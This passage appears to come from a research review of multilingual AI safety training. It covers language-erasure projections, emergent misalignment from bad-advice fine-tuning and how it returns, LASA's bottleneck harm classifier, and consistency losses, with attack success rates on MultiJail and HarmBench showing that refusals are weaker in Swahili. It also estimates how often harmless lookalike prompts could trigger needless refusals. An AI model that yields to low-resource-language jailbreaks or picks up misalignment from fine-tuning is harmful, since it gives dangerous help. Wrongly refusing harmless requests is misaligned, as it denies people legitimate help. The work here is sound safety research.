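The successful projection also stopped the model from learning the bad advice it was trained on, and its score for following that advice fell from 0.902 to zero. The projection may have removed the model's capacity to play a reckless character at all. The random subspace also carried a different amount of variance than the persona subspace, a weakness shared by the random controls for language erasure in encoders.

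### How a blocked trait can return

*BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) replaced the projection with a penalty. It targeted 20 sparse-autoencoder features in layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B that could both cause misalignment and reverse it. The penalty grew whenever fine-tuning pushed one of these features in the direction associated with misalignment, beyond its level in the original model. Averaged over six kinds of harmful training data, the penalty reduced misalignment by 93% and made 2.72% more of the answers incoherent.

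When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. Freezing the layers after the penalised one did not prevent this. Restoring the original model's vectors at the penalised layer removed the misalignment, so other features in that layer must have been carrying it. Adding newly found features to the penalty kept misalignment lower. Nadaf reports that misalignment did not return under the projection during a second pass through the data.

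Information about language has many such alternative routes. After Punglia and colleagues projected ten language directions out of their models, retrained probes could still identify the language almost perfectly. Training will use the remaining language information if that reduces the loss. This would happen if, for example, the harmful examples were all in English and the harmless ones were in many languages, because language would then predict when to refuse.

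The form of the edit matters too. In a different experiment, Drake and Eberstadt trained models on bad medical advice while steering their vectors away from the misalignment direction by a fixed amount. Misaligned answers rose from 19.2% to 28.4% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 24.2% to 49.7% in the 7-billion-parameter version. Steering with random vectors caused no rise. They suggest that training compensated by moving the model further along the misalignment direction. A projection holds the component along that direction at zero, so training cannot compensate in this way. Mean-centring shifts each language's vectors by a fixed amount, so applying it only during training might lead to the same kind of compensation.

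### Aligning words after separating out language

Yamamoto and colleagues apply a LEACE eraser during fine-tuning, but they use it to decide which part of each vector to train. Their method, CAROT, compares a sentence with its English translation and computes a target vector for each token in four steps:

1. LEACE splits the vector of each token *i* into a language-agnostic part *a*ᵢ and a language-specific part *s*ᵢ.
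2. The cost of matching token *i* to English token *j* is ‖Σ^(−1/2)(*a*ᵢ − *a*ⱼ)‖², where Σ is the covariance matrix of the sentence vectors. This is the squared distance between the two language-agnostic parts after whitening.
3. Optimal transport, a technique for finding the cheapest way to move one set of points onto another, produces a table of matches between the tokens. Some tokens may stay unmatched, such as the particles *wa* and *ga* in the Japanese for "I like dogs". A filter discards matches spread over too many tokens.
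4. The target *â*ᵢ is a weighted average of *a*ᵢ and the English parts matched to it. The more confident the match, the more weight the English parts get.

Yamamoto and colleagues first tested these targets by putting them into finished models. At one early or middle layer, they replaced each prompt token's vector with *â*ᵢ + *s*ᵢ and let the model continue. The table gives average accuracy in percent over five to nine languages, before and after the replacement.

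| Model | Academic questions | Factual recall | Reading comprehension | Questions about a passage, free answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.4 → 49.8 | 68.4 → 73.3 | 74.7 → 81.9 | 35.0 → 41.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.4 → 51.8 | 67.5 → 75.8 | 64.2 → 66.0 | 21.9 → 26.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.8 → 59.6 | 56.8 → 68.0 | 62.3 → 62.5 | 45.5 → 45.6 |

Language fidelity fell in 11 of the 12 cases, even though the method puts the language-specific part back. The largest drop, 5.2 points, was in Llama's free answers, where accuracy rose by 6.2 points, so it's unclear from the table whether joint accuracy improved there.

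The team also ran Zhao and colleagues' suppression method on the same tasks, using separate questions to choose one pair of strengths for each model. In all three models, the method raised accuracy on reading comprehension but lowered it on academic questions by 0.9 to 4.7 points. Zhao and colleagues had reported gains on academic questions in every model they tested, so those gains may depend on the tuning.

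CAROT's replacement step needs an English translation of every prompt, so it is close to showing the model the English version. The gains are therefore better evidence that the targets are good than that the method is practical. Omitting the LEACE step, which first separates out language, lowered accuracy in nine of the 12 comparisons but raised Llama's score on academic questions to 55.7%.

To remove the need for translations at use, Yamamoto and colleagues trained models to produce the targets themselves. For a sentence of *n* tokens, the alignment loss is

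*L* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ ‖Σ^(−1/2)(*a*ᵢ − *â*ᵢ)‖² / ‖Σ^(−1/2)*â*ᵢ‖²

where Σᵢ means a sum over the tokens. The loss measures how far each language-agnostic part lies from its target, relative to the length of the target. It is zero when they coincide. The language-specific part does not appear in the formula, so the loss puts no direct pressure on it. During the first half of training, the team alternated between this loss and ordinary training on instructions and answers. The second half used only the ordinary training, so that the models could learn to generate text from the aligned vectors.

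They fine-tuned the three base models in English, French, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, with at most 2,000 instruction examples per language. They then compared CAROT with ordinary fine-tuning and with an alignment method by Liu and Niehues on three tasks, in the training languages and in others. CAROT came first in 11 of 18 comparisons, whereas three equally good methods would each win about six. But the comparisons share models and tasks, so they are weaker evidence than 18 independent ones would be. CAROT's gains were also smaller than those from inserting the targets directly.

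Yamamoto and colleagues suspect that the eraser became outdated. They had fitted it before training and kept it fixed while the model's vectors changed. When they fitted a new eraser to the trained Llama, its main directions differed from the old eraser's by 40.3° on average. This figure may overstate the change, because the comparison covered 50 directions and an eraser for 12 languages removes at most 11. They suggest refitting the eraser periodically during training.

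After erasure, a new linear classifier could still identify the six languages the eraser was not fitted on, including Swahili, almost 100% of the time. If a developer used such an eraser during safety training, refusals could still come to depend on features that English shares with the 12 fitted languages but not with Swahili.

### Pulling translations together in the middle layers

The competing method comes from *Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Liu and Niehues, 2025). Liu and Niehues first tested how similarly Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 represent translations of the same sentence, by comparing average token vectors to find each sentence's translation in 1,190 language pairs. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, but the average stayed below 50% and was less than half as high for low-resource languages. Languages with higher accuracy gained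 more from fine-tuning in other languages. Ordinary fine-tuning left the accuracy almost unchanged.

Liu and Niehues therefore alternated task training with a second loss at the middle layer. For a sentence *s* and its translation *t*, this loss is

*L* = −log [exp(sim(*h*ₛ, *h*ₜ)/τ) / Σᵥ exp(sim(*h*ₛ, *h*ᵥ)/τ)]

Here *h* is a sentence's average vector, sim is cosine similarity, and the sum runs over the candidate sentences in the batch. The constant τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the closest candidates. The loss is low when *s* is much more similar to its own translation than to the other sentences.

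The model can lower this loss by improving the meaning match alone, so it can keep the information it needs to choose the output language. If all the candidates are in one language, the language match adds the same amount to every similarity, as it does in search, and cancels from the fraction.

The main test was slot filling, or labelling details such as times and places in a user's command. Liu and Niehues fine-tuned on labelled examples in five high-resource languages and tested in 15 others. For five of the 15 (Welsh, Javanese, Japanese, Swahili and Tagalog), the alignment loss also used translations, often only a few hundred sentences per language. The table gives scores without and with the alignment loss. Slot-filling scores are F1, which penalises both missed and wrong labels.

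| Model | Five training languages | 15 other languages | The five aligned languages among them | Finding translations, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 76.6 → 77.0 | 60.2 → 61.7 | 51.7 → 55.5 | 39.4 → 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.3 → 77.0 | 53.5 → 55.3 | 41.6 → 46.5 | 20.9 → 20.5 |

Most of the benefit went to the aligned languages, while the other ten gained 0.4 points on average. The figures in the last column also weaken the case that better alignment causes better transfer. Llama's accuracy at finding translations nearly doubled, but its score in other languages rose by only 1.5 points, less than the 1.8-point rise in Qwen, whose accuracy did not improve.

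The results depended on both the layer and the languages chosen. In Llama, applying the loss at layer 8 of 32 lowered the average for the 15 languages to 58.0, below ordinary fine-tuning. Applying it at the last layer gave 62.0, slightly more than at the middle layer, but the gains were less even. Aligning only high-resource languages raised the average just slightly, from 60.2 to 60.4.

Performance dropped on some other tasks. When Llama had to extract names from longer texts and write them in a structured format, its score fell by 1.0 point in the training languages and rose by 0.5 in the others. Qwen became slightly worse at translating between English and its training languages.

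Liu and Niehues also trained the alignment and the task separately and averaged the two sets of added parameters. The resulting model scored 61.3 in the 15 languages, close to the 61.7 from joint training. A developer might be able to add alignment to a safety-trained model in the same way, without repeating the safety training. It is uncertain whether refusals would carry over between languages as slot filling did. A gain of one or two points would also make little difference in a language where a model fails to refuse most harmful requests.

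### Erasing language only during safety training

The version of the proposal closest to CAFT would project out the language subspace during safety training and remove the projection before use. A limited search of preprints found no study that erases language identity, safety-trains the model and then measures refusals in languages absent from the training, though one may exist under another name. Among the closest matches, *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) identifies internal pathways that carry safety in several languages and targets them in safety training. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) takes refusal directions found in one language and removes them from models responding to harmful prompts in others. LASA trains refusals from the layer where representations reflect meaning more than language.

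Removing the projection before the model is used could help it answer in the right language. The later layers would again receive the information they need to answer in Swahili, and if the argument about Δ*W* roughly holds, training would have barely changed how they process it.

The refusals used in training could still spoil this. If they are all in English, a model that can't tell the language of the prompt learns to start every refusal in English. When the developer removes the projection, the restored information makes the model more likely to answer a Swahili prompt in Swahili, but the new habit makes it more likely to answer in English. Adding refusals in other languages does not solve the problem, because with the projection on, the model cannot tell which language to begin in and learns to guess. Leaving the first few words of each refusal out of the loss would avoid teaching the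 model to guess, but those words largely determine whether it refuses.

The refusals themselves may also weaken when the language information returns. Suppose a model refuses when

*a* × harm + *b* × language > 0.6

where harm is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one, and language is +1 for English and −1 for Swahili. At the start, *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.4. The model already handles English correctly, so further training on English examples gives it little reason to change. Projecting out language sets the language term to zero. Harmful prompts then score only 0.5, so training has to raise *a*. It can't change *b*, which now has no effect on the loss. Suppose training stops at *a* = 0.8.

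| Prompt | Score before training | After training, projection on | After training, projection removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, harmful | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| English, harmless | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Swahili, harmful | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Swahili, harmless | −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |

The model refuses harmful prompts in both languages while the projection is on. When the projection is removed, the old weight on language lowers the harmful Swahili prompt's score below the threshold again, so the model answers it, even though the score is higher than before training. Training would have to raise *a* above 1.0 to prevent this, and it may stop earlier because the loss is already low.

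The success of CAFT is weak evidence against this worry. CAFT only needs an unwanted trait to be absent when the model is used, so it would appear to work even if turning off the projection weakened everything the model had learned, including behaviour that safety training needs to keep. The model that Drake and Eberstadt trained kept most of its insecure coding after the projection was turned off, which is encouraging, but they had removed only one direction. A subspace for 12 languages has up to 11 directions, and later layers normally rely on them to produce text, so training would probably adapt more to their absence.

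Riché and colleagues raise a related concern, citing evidence that a model can tie what it learns to a prompt that accompanies every training example and show less of it when the prompt is missing. A projection that is always on during training could have the same effect.

The developer could avoid the mismatch by keeping the projection in the middle layers when the model is used and adding the stored language component back in later layers, as CAROT does within a single layer. Freezing the later layers during safety training would stop them from learning refusals that depend on the restored component. But the eraser would have to cover the user's language, and the one fitted by Yamamoto and colleagues did not cover Swahili. Alternatively, the developer could gradually remove the projection towards the end of training. The model could then adjust to having the language information back, but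 at each step without the full projection it could also learn refusals that depend on that information.

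## Training refusals from the layer where meaning outweighs language

A developer who wants refusals to work regardless of language can detect harm at a layer where language matters least, instead of erasing language identity. This leaves the residual stream unchanged, so later layers still have the information they need to answer in Swahili, for example. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *LASA*, with safety training in English, Chinese and Korean and tests in ten languages. Their method, Language-Agnostic Semantic Alignment, finds the layer, trains a small classifier there to recognise harmful prompts, and then trains the model to answer given the classifier's verdict.

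### Finding the layer

Yang and colleagues translated a set of queries into several languages and recorded the model's vectors for every version at every layer. They then compared two ways of grouping the vectors, by language and by query, using the silhouette score, a standard measure of how well a grouping fits. For a vector *x*, let *a* be its average distance to the other members of its own group and *b* its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. Its silhouette is

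*s*(*x*) = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

This value runs from −1 to 1. It is near 1 when *x* is much closer to its own group than to any other, and negative when *x* is closer to another group. A grouping's score is the average of this value over all vectors. The semantic bottleneck is the layer where grouping by query outscores grouping by language by the largest margin.

Suppose that vectors have two entries, one for meaning and one for language. A question about building a bomb is at (5, 1) in English and (5, −1) in Swahili, and a question about starting an illegal brothel is at (−5, 1) and (−5, −1). If we group the vectors by query, each is 2 away from its translation and an average of about 10.1 from the other pair, so its silhouette score is 0.80. If we group them by language, each is 10 away from the other vector in its language and an average of about 6.1 from the two in the other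 language, so its score is −0.39. If language varied by 5 and meaning by 1, the two scores would be swapped.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the language score is high in the early layers, dips in the middle and rises again towards the output, while the query score does the opposite. The difference peaks at layer 14 of 32. In seven models from the Llama and Qwen families, the bottleneck lies between about 43% and 68% of the way through the network. Yang and colleagues conclude that its position scales with the number of layers, though it falls at layer 29 in both Qwen2.5-14B (48 layers) and Qwen2.5-32B (64 layers). The position hardly changed when they used different translation software.

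Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, had earlier used a simpler rule. They took the average similarity between English sentences and their translations, subtracted the average similarity between unrelated sentences, and chose the layer where the difference was largest. In Llama-3.3-70B, this was layer 57 of 81, slightly deeper than the range Yang and colleagues found. Both rules select a layer even in a model where language outweighs meaning at every layer, because some layer must have the highest value.

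### A classifier and a written warning

In the second stage, Yang and colleagues freeze the model and train a small MLP on the bottleneck vectors of harmful and harmless prompts. The MLP outputs a number *z* that is high when the prompt looks harmful. The MLP adds roughly a quarter of a percent to the size of an eight-billion-parameter model.

In the third stage, they fine-tune the model with *z* as an extra input. They mainly use KTO, a form of preference tuning that needs only a "good" or "bad" label on each answer, where DPO needs pairs. For an answer *y* to a prompt *x*, the training signal depends on

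*r* = log [*P*(*y* | *x*, *z*) / *P*₀(*y* | *x*, *z*)]

where *P* is the probability under the model in training and *P*₀ the probability under a fixed reference model. Training raises *r* for good answers and lowers it for bad ones.

According to an appendix, the model receives *z* through a written English message, rather than as a number as the notation suggests. When the classifier detects harm, the system inserts this message before the model's answer. The message reports a harmful query and tells the model to refuse and "provide a safe response in the user's language". When the classifier detects no harm, the model answers as usual.

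This design avoids the conflict between refusing regardless of language and answering in the right language. The classifier passes on only a yes or no, which doesn't reveal the prompt's language, while the full residual stream still carries that information to the later layers. But LASA may not change what the model's own refusals depend on, because the model can learn to obey the classifier's warning without learning anything new about harmful requests in Swahili.

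Like the eraser in CAROT, the classifier may become outdated as fine-tuning changes the model's vectors. The learning rates were very low (at most 10⁻⁶), so the shift was probably small.

### Results in ten languages

Yang and colleagues compared LASA with supervised fine-tuning and five forms of preference tuning, all using the same three languages. GPT-4o wrote explicit refusals to prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and translated them into Chinese and Korean. It also judged the answers to harmful test prompts from MultiJail and a translated HarmBench. The table shows attack success rates in percent for the original models, the baseline with the lowest average for each model, and LASA. ORPO, the best baseline for Qwen, combines supervised and preference training in one step.

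| Model and training | MultiJail, Swahili | MultiJail, Bengali | MultiJail, ten languages | HarmBench, Swahili | HarmBench, Bengali | HarmBench, ten languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 46 | 39 | 21.0 | 58 | 65 | 28.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, KTO | 19 | 9 | 3.4 | 25 | 15 | 5.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LASA | 8 | 5 | 1.7 | 16 | 17 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 56 | 27 | 12.5 | 86 | 52 | 25.1 |
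| Qwen2.5-7B, ORPO | 45 | 12 | 6.4 | 56 | 14 | 7.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LASA | 13 | 5 | 2.5 | 25 | 16 | 5.6 |

Averaged over both benchmarks, LASA reduced Llama's attack success rate from 24.7% to 2.8%. Most of this reduction doesn't need LASA, since KTO alone reached 4.4%. LASA made a much larger difference for Qwen in Swahili. On MultiJail, the original model gave harmful answers to 56% of the Swahili prompts, and LASA reduced this to 13%. The six baselines left the rate between 44% and 57%, although they nearly eliminated harmful answers in English. One of them, MPO, was designed to carry safety from strong languages to weak ones.

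Swahili accounts for most of LASA's advantage over the best baselines, so the evidence that LASA carries refusals into languages where ordinary training fails comes largely from one language. In Llama, the average rate over the other nine languages and both benchmarks is 1.8% for LASA and 2.4% for KTO. In Qwen, it is 2.4% for LASA and 2.1% for ORPO. In Bengali, LASA did better than these baselines on MultiJail but slightly worse on HarmBench. Javanese, the third low-resource language in the test, provides little evidence because Llama's rate there was only 9% to 12% before any training.

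The Swahili scores are also the least reliable. When people checked GPT-4o's verdicts on 200 of Llama's answers, they agreed with 96.5% overall but only 80% in Swahili, or about 16 of 20. Such errors can't easily explain the difference between 13% and 44% in Qwen unless they favoured LASA. The difference between 8% and 19% in Llama is less certain.

Yang and colleagues also tested larger Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models, with up to 32 billion parameters. LASA's average stayed at about 4%.

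### What the classifier adds to ordinary training

Comparing each training method with and without the classifier shows more clearly what the classifier contributes. The table gives the attack success rate, averaged over the two benchmarks, first without the classifier and then with it.

| Training method | Llama, ten languages | Llama, Swahili | Qwen, ten languages | Qwen, Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
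| KTO | 4.4 → 2.8 | 22.0 → 12.0 | 10.7 → 4.1 | 65.0 → 19.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8.5 → 4.0 | 41.5 → 19.0 | 8.9 → 3.2 | 59.0 → 15.5 |
| ORPO | 4.7 → 2.9 | 25.5 → 18.5 | 7.0 → 3.7 | 50.5 → 28.5 |

The rate fell in every case, whichever training method the team used. The classifier and its warning clearly help, but the reason is less certain. It may be that the classifier reads a layer where language matters little, or simply that the system now has a dedicated harm detector.

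To test this, Yang and colleagues trained the classifier on other layers of Llama, two near the input and two near the output. Results worsened towards both ends. The attack success rate was 8.0% with the classifier on the final layer, compared with 2.8% at the bottleneck and 4.4% for KTO with no classifier. So a badly placed classifier can make the model less safe than having none. A likely reason is that the model comes to rely on the warning. The warning accompanies harmful prompts in training, so the model can learn to refuse only when it appears. It may then answer a harmful Swahili prompt that the classifier misses, even if KTO alone would have taught it to refuse.

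The layer test compared the bottleneck with layers near the ends and not with its neighbours, so it can't show that the silhouette rule finds the best layer. The outer layers also differ from the middle in more than language. Early layers have done little to combine words into a request, and the last layers are mostly preparing the next token, so a harm classifier might do badly in both places even if every prompt were in English. A direct test would erase language from the final layer with LEACE before training the classifier there. If language was the obstacle, the classifier should then work almost as well as one at the bottleneck.

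### How much language remains at the bottleneck

A layer can cluster prompts by meaning and still clearly encode their language. In the example with the bomb and the brothel, prompts cluster by meaning, yet the sign of the second entry always identifies the language. The same is true of layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the bottleneck that LASA uses. *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for steering models between languages, reports that linear probes identify the language with more than 99% accuracy from that layer onwards. This fits the finding that retrained probes could still identify the language after projection in models solving mathematics problems.

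Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, go further and dispute that middle layers are language-neutral. They trained a classifier to identify about 200 languages from the vectors of Llama 3.2 1B, a much smaller model with 16 layers. Its average F1 score was 0.91 at the first layer and never fell below 0.88. They also compared sentences from parliamentary proceedings in Portuguese, Spanish and French with the average vector of each language. At layer 8, at least 98% of the sentences were closest to the average for their own language. Martins and Dunn conclude that the vectors at every layer are organised more by language than by content.

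The second test doesn't establish that, because nearly every sentence can be closest to its own language's average even in a layer that clusters strongly by meaning. In the two-query example, the English average is (0, 1) and the Swahili average is (0, −1). The English bomb question, at (5, 1), is closer to the English average, but its nearest neighbour is its Swahili translation. Their results are therefore evidence against the claim that middle layers are free of language information, but not against a semantic bottleneck as Yang and colleagues define it.

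Some models come closer to discarding language identity in their middle layers. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studied a multilingual mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. A probe identified the language with 99.6% accuracy at layer 1, 40% at layer 11 and 96% by layer 18, compared with 17% for random guessing. Harm became linearly readable in the same middle layers, along nearly the same direction in English and the Indian languages tested.

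A harm classifier trained in one language can work in another even when a layer's activations reveal the language, provided that language differences are small next to differences in harm. Suppose a middle layer places harmful prompts at 5 and harmless ones at −5 on a harm axis, with English at 1 and Swahili at −1 on a language axis. A classifier trained only on English scores each prompt by adding its harm value to half its language value. The weight of one half is arbitrary, because language never varies in the training data. Harmful English prompts score 5.5 and harmless ones −4.5, so the classifier sets its threshold halfway between them, at 0.5. Harmful Swahili prompts score 4.5 and harmless ones −5.5, so it labels both correctly.

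Now suppose an outer layer has the sizes reversed, with harm at ±1 and language at ±5. The same classifier gives harmful English prompts 3.5 and harmless ones 1.5, with a threshold of 2.5. Harmful Swahili prompts score −1.5, so it misses all of them. The language can be read perfectly from both layers, but the classifier's arbitrary weight on it causes errors only in the outer one. LASA trains on three languages, which discourages arbitrary weights on the directions that separate those three. The weights on directions that separate Swahili from them remain unconstrained, so it still helps if the differences along those directions are small.

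This is a weaker requirement than erasure, and it makes the layer result easier to reconcile with the probes. It also suggests that removing every trace of language may be unnecessary, at least for recognising harm.

### Whether the refusals themselves became independent of language

Verma and colleagues trained a classifier to detect harmful prompts without changing the language model. The classifier is an MLP with two hidden layers, trained on vectors from layer 57 of Llama-3.3-70B for 2,800 prompts translated into many languages. Its accuracy averaged 86.22% across 53 natural languages, half of which were left out of its training data. On MultiJail, where every prompt is harmful, it detected 93.83%, compared with 82.00% for PolyGuard, a separate multilingual safety model trained on far more data.

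Blocking every prompt that Verma and colleagues' classifier flagged would let through about 6% of MultiJail prompts, even if the model itself refused none. LASA's rates of 1.7% and 2.5% on the same benchmark are lower, but they come from smaller models, a different set of training languages, and a classifier combined with refusal training. The comparison at least makes it plausible that the classifier accounts for most of LASA's gain in Swahili.

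Yang and colleagues don't report two tests that would largely show where LASA's improvement comes from. One would add the classifier and its warning to the original model, without fine-tuning, to show how much the third stage contributes. The other would switch off the classifier in the finished model to show whether the model's own refusals in Swahili had improved. If those refusals disappear along with the warning, LASA has added a filter to the model and left its refusals as dependent on language as before. Consistency training, by contrast, tries to change how the model itself responds to translations.

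The warning could also help for a reason unrelated to language identity. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that harm can still be detected in a model's representations in low-resource languages, even as refusals fall. If so, the original model represents the harm but fails to act on it, and a written instruction prompts it to refuse.

### Recognising harm and general competence in a language

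LASA can only work where the bottleneck vectors reflect what a prompt means. Yang and colleagues tested this by comparing the classifier's accuracy in Swahili with the model's score on academic questions from MMLU, translated into Swahili. Across the Qwen2.5 models, the two followed the curve

harm accuracy = *c*(1 − *a e*^(−*bk*))

where *k* is the MMLU score and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants fitted to the data. Accuracy at recognising harm rises quickly at first and then levels off at *c*. The fit is very close, with an *R*² of 0.988, where 1 would be perfect. Curves for Thai and for the Qwen3 models fit somewhat less well, with an average of about 0.90.

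If the curve holds, a model needs only moderate competence in a language before a harm classifier trained on other languages works well in it, and better multilingual models should need less safety data in each language. But the curve has three adjustable constants, and the paper lists only six sizes of Qwen2.5, so a close fit was likely. Because larger models are also better at nearly everything, including English, the curve can't show that competence in Swahili, rather than size, improves the recognition of harm. Comparing several languages within one model would separate the two.

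The general idea agrees with the probe results of Ifebi and colleagues, in which harm became hard to detect from the late layers in Yoruba and Zulu. LASA's tests do not cover such languages. In Swahili, Bengali and Javanese, Llama and Qwen averaged 43% to 44% on translated MMLU, well above the 25% expected from guessing.

### Prompts whose harm is only implied

The classifier reads the prompt once, halfway through the network, so it can miss harm that takes several steps to infer. Yang and colleagues tested this with prompts in which emojis replace some of the words. The emojis closely match the original words in the easier set and only hint at the meaning in the harder one. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

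| Prompts | Original model | Supervised fine-tuning | KTO | ORPO | MPO | LASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close match | 29 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| Indirect hint | 33 | 10 | 15 | 4 | 21 | 11 |

LASA tied for the best result on the easier prompts, but ORPO, without a classifier, did much better on the harder ones. LASA still beat KTO, the training method it builds on, on both sets of prompts.

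The scoring of the harder prompts is also doubtful. One published example began as a request for help buying illegal drugs online. The emoji version is about "risk assessment and prevention", and the model responds by explaining what each emoji might mean. The paper labels this answer unsafe, but the accompanying text describes it as a safe answer to a misread request. Some of the 11% may be cases where the model misunderstood the prompt and gave no harmful help.

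### Capability and harmless requests

The table shows general benchmark scores before and after LASA. MT-Bench scores are grades out of 10 for answers to open-ended questions, and the other two columns are percentages. Judging by the scales, the MGSM and MT-Bench headings are swapped in the published table.

| Model and language | MMLU | MGSM | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, English | 65.0 → 65.0 | 87.2 → 88.8 | 7.41 → 7.54 |
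| Llama-3.1-8B, multilingual | 48.5 → 50.0 | 66.3 → 67.3 | 5.69 → 5.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, English | 67.5 → 70.0 | 91.6 → 91.2 | 7.89 → 7.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multilingual | 48.8 → 58.3 | 61.1 → 59.4 | 6.41 → 6.21 |

General ability shows no sign of a large drop, although Qwen's scores fell slightly on MGSM and MT-Bench. Its gain of 9.5 points on multilingual MMLU is too large to credit to safety training. The fine-tuning data included general instructions, which may have improved the format of its answers.

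These benchmarks contain few questions that sound dangerous, so they barely measure over-refusal. Yang and colleagues ran no over-refusal test and limited the study to requests that are clearly harmful or clearly harmless.

A related experiment suggests that borderline requests could be a serious problem in weaker languages. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, trained linear harm probes on English prompts in Qwen2.5-7B and applied them to translations. In Swahili, the probe ranked a harmful prompt above an ordinary harmless instruction 99.1% of the time. When both kinds of prompt came from XSTest, where harmless requests resemble harmful ones, the figure fell to 78.6% in Swahili, compared with 99.3% in French.

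As a rough estimate, if the probe's scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 90% of the harmful Swahili prompts would wrongly flag about 2% of the ordinary instructions but 56% of the lookalikes. LASA would insert an instruction to refuse each time a prompt was wrongly flagged. LASA's classifier is nonlinear and trains on three languages, so it may do better than a linear probe trained on English. But the layer where language matters least may not be the best one for telling harmful prompts from lookalikes. In English, Balani and Panda's probe separated the XSTest prompts best at layer 23 of 28, while the bottleneck in the same model is at layer 19.

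### The language of the refusals

Yang and colleagues don't measure how often LASA's refusals are in the prompt's language. The warning includes an explicit instruction to use that language, and a similar instruction largely restored the output language in the mathematics experiments. Nine of the ten LASA answers printed in the appendix are in the prompt's language.

The exception is a request in Italian for a post persuading people to feed cats lilies, which are poisonous to them. The original model and the supervised fine-tuned model answer in Italian, but LASA's refusal is in Swahili. The paper labels the request as Swahili, so the mismatch may come from a mistake in preparing the examples.

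Some of the refusals are in the right language but make little sense. When asked in Swahili how to print a gun, Qwen with LASA gives a reply that begins, in the paper's translation, "Peacefully and without loss". The judge had to call an answer safe if it refused or contained nothing unsafe, so a garbled reply counts as a success. Part of the fall from 56% to 13% in Swahili could therefore come from answers that are harmless because they are unintelligible. Scoring language quality separately, as Azime and colleagues did for African languages, would show how large that part is.

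## Training a model to treat translations alike

LASA adds a harm detector to a model. Other researchers try to change the model's own refusals without erasing language identity. Some train the model to represent a question and its translations similarly. Others look for neurons that are involved in refusal across several languages, and train only those neurons.

### A loss that pulls translations onto one line

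Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, add a consistency loss to ordinary safety training in English. They compute it for each training prompt as follows:

1. Run the model on the prompt in *m* languages and take the vector at the last prompt token, by default from the final layer.
2. Pass each vector through a small linear map, which trains along with the model, and scale the result to length 1.
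3. Place the results side by side as the columns of a matrix and compute its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σₘ.
4. Compute *L* = −log [exp(σ₁/τ) / Σⱼ exp(σⱼ/τ)], where τ is a constant.

If the vectors for all the translations lie along one line, only σ₁ is nonzero and the loss is close to its minimum. With two languages whose vectors have cosine similarity *c* ≥ 0, the singular values are √(1 + *c*) and √(1 − *c*). At τ = 0.2, raising *c* from 0.2 to 0.9 lowers the loss from 0.31 to 0.005.

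The total loss is the English safety loss plus *L* times a weight. The English loss teaches the model to refuse, and *L* is meant to carry the refusal over, so training needs no answers in Swahili. Bu and colleagues used 2,835 English prompts, each with a safe and an unsafe English answer, and had GPT-4o translate only the prompts. This took about 1.8 million tokens of training text, compared with 0.6 million for DPO in English and 15 million for MPO, which also needs translated answers.

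A model could lower *L* by giving every sentence the same vector, because nothing in *L* keeps different questions apart. The alignment loss of Liu and Niehues prevents this by comparing a sentence's translation with other sentences. The training prompts come from a safety dataset, filtered to keep those with one safe and one unsafe answer, so probably few of them are plainly harmless. A model could therefore do well in training by giving every Swahili prompt a vector like those of English prompts that trigger a refusal.

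### Near-perfect safety scores, and what they may contain

Bu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B in ten languages using DPO, with and without the consistency loss. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4o judged safe on 180 held-out prompts from the same dataset.

| Model and training | English | Bengali | Swahili | Kurdish | Ten languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 93.3 | 53.3 | 6.1 | 12.2 | 59.6 |
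| Qwen2.5-7B, DPO in English | 99.4 | 70.6 | 7.2 | 17.2 | 66.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DPO and consistency | 99.4 | 95.0 | 92.8 | 97.2 | 95.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B, original | 95.6 | 92.2 | 94.4 | 18.9 | 81.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B, DPO in English | 95.0 | 92.0 | 90.9 | 16.6 | 81.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B, DPO and consistency | 98.3 | 95.6 | 95.6 | 95.0 | 96.8 |

English DPO alone hardly helped in Swahili or Kurdish, while the consistency loss brought every language above 90%. On MultiJail, Qwen's attack success rate in Swahili was 30.8% before training, 25.1% after DPO and 0.6% with the consistency loss. In five languages not used in training (Korean, Italian, Javanese, Thai and Vietnamese), the average rate fell from 3.6% after DPO to 0.5% with the consistency loss. These languages are an easy test of transfer because the original Qwen already gave harmful answers to at most 10% of the prompts in each.

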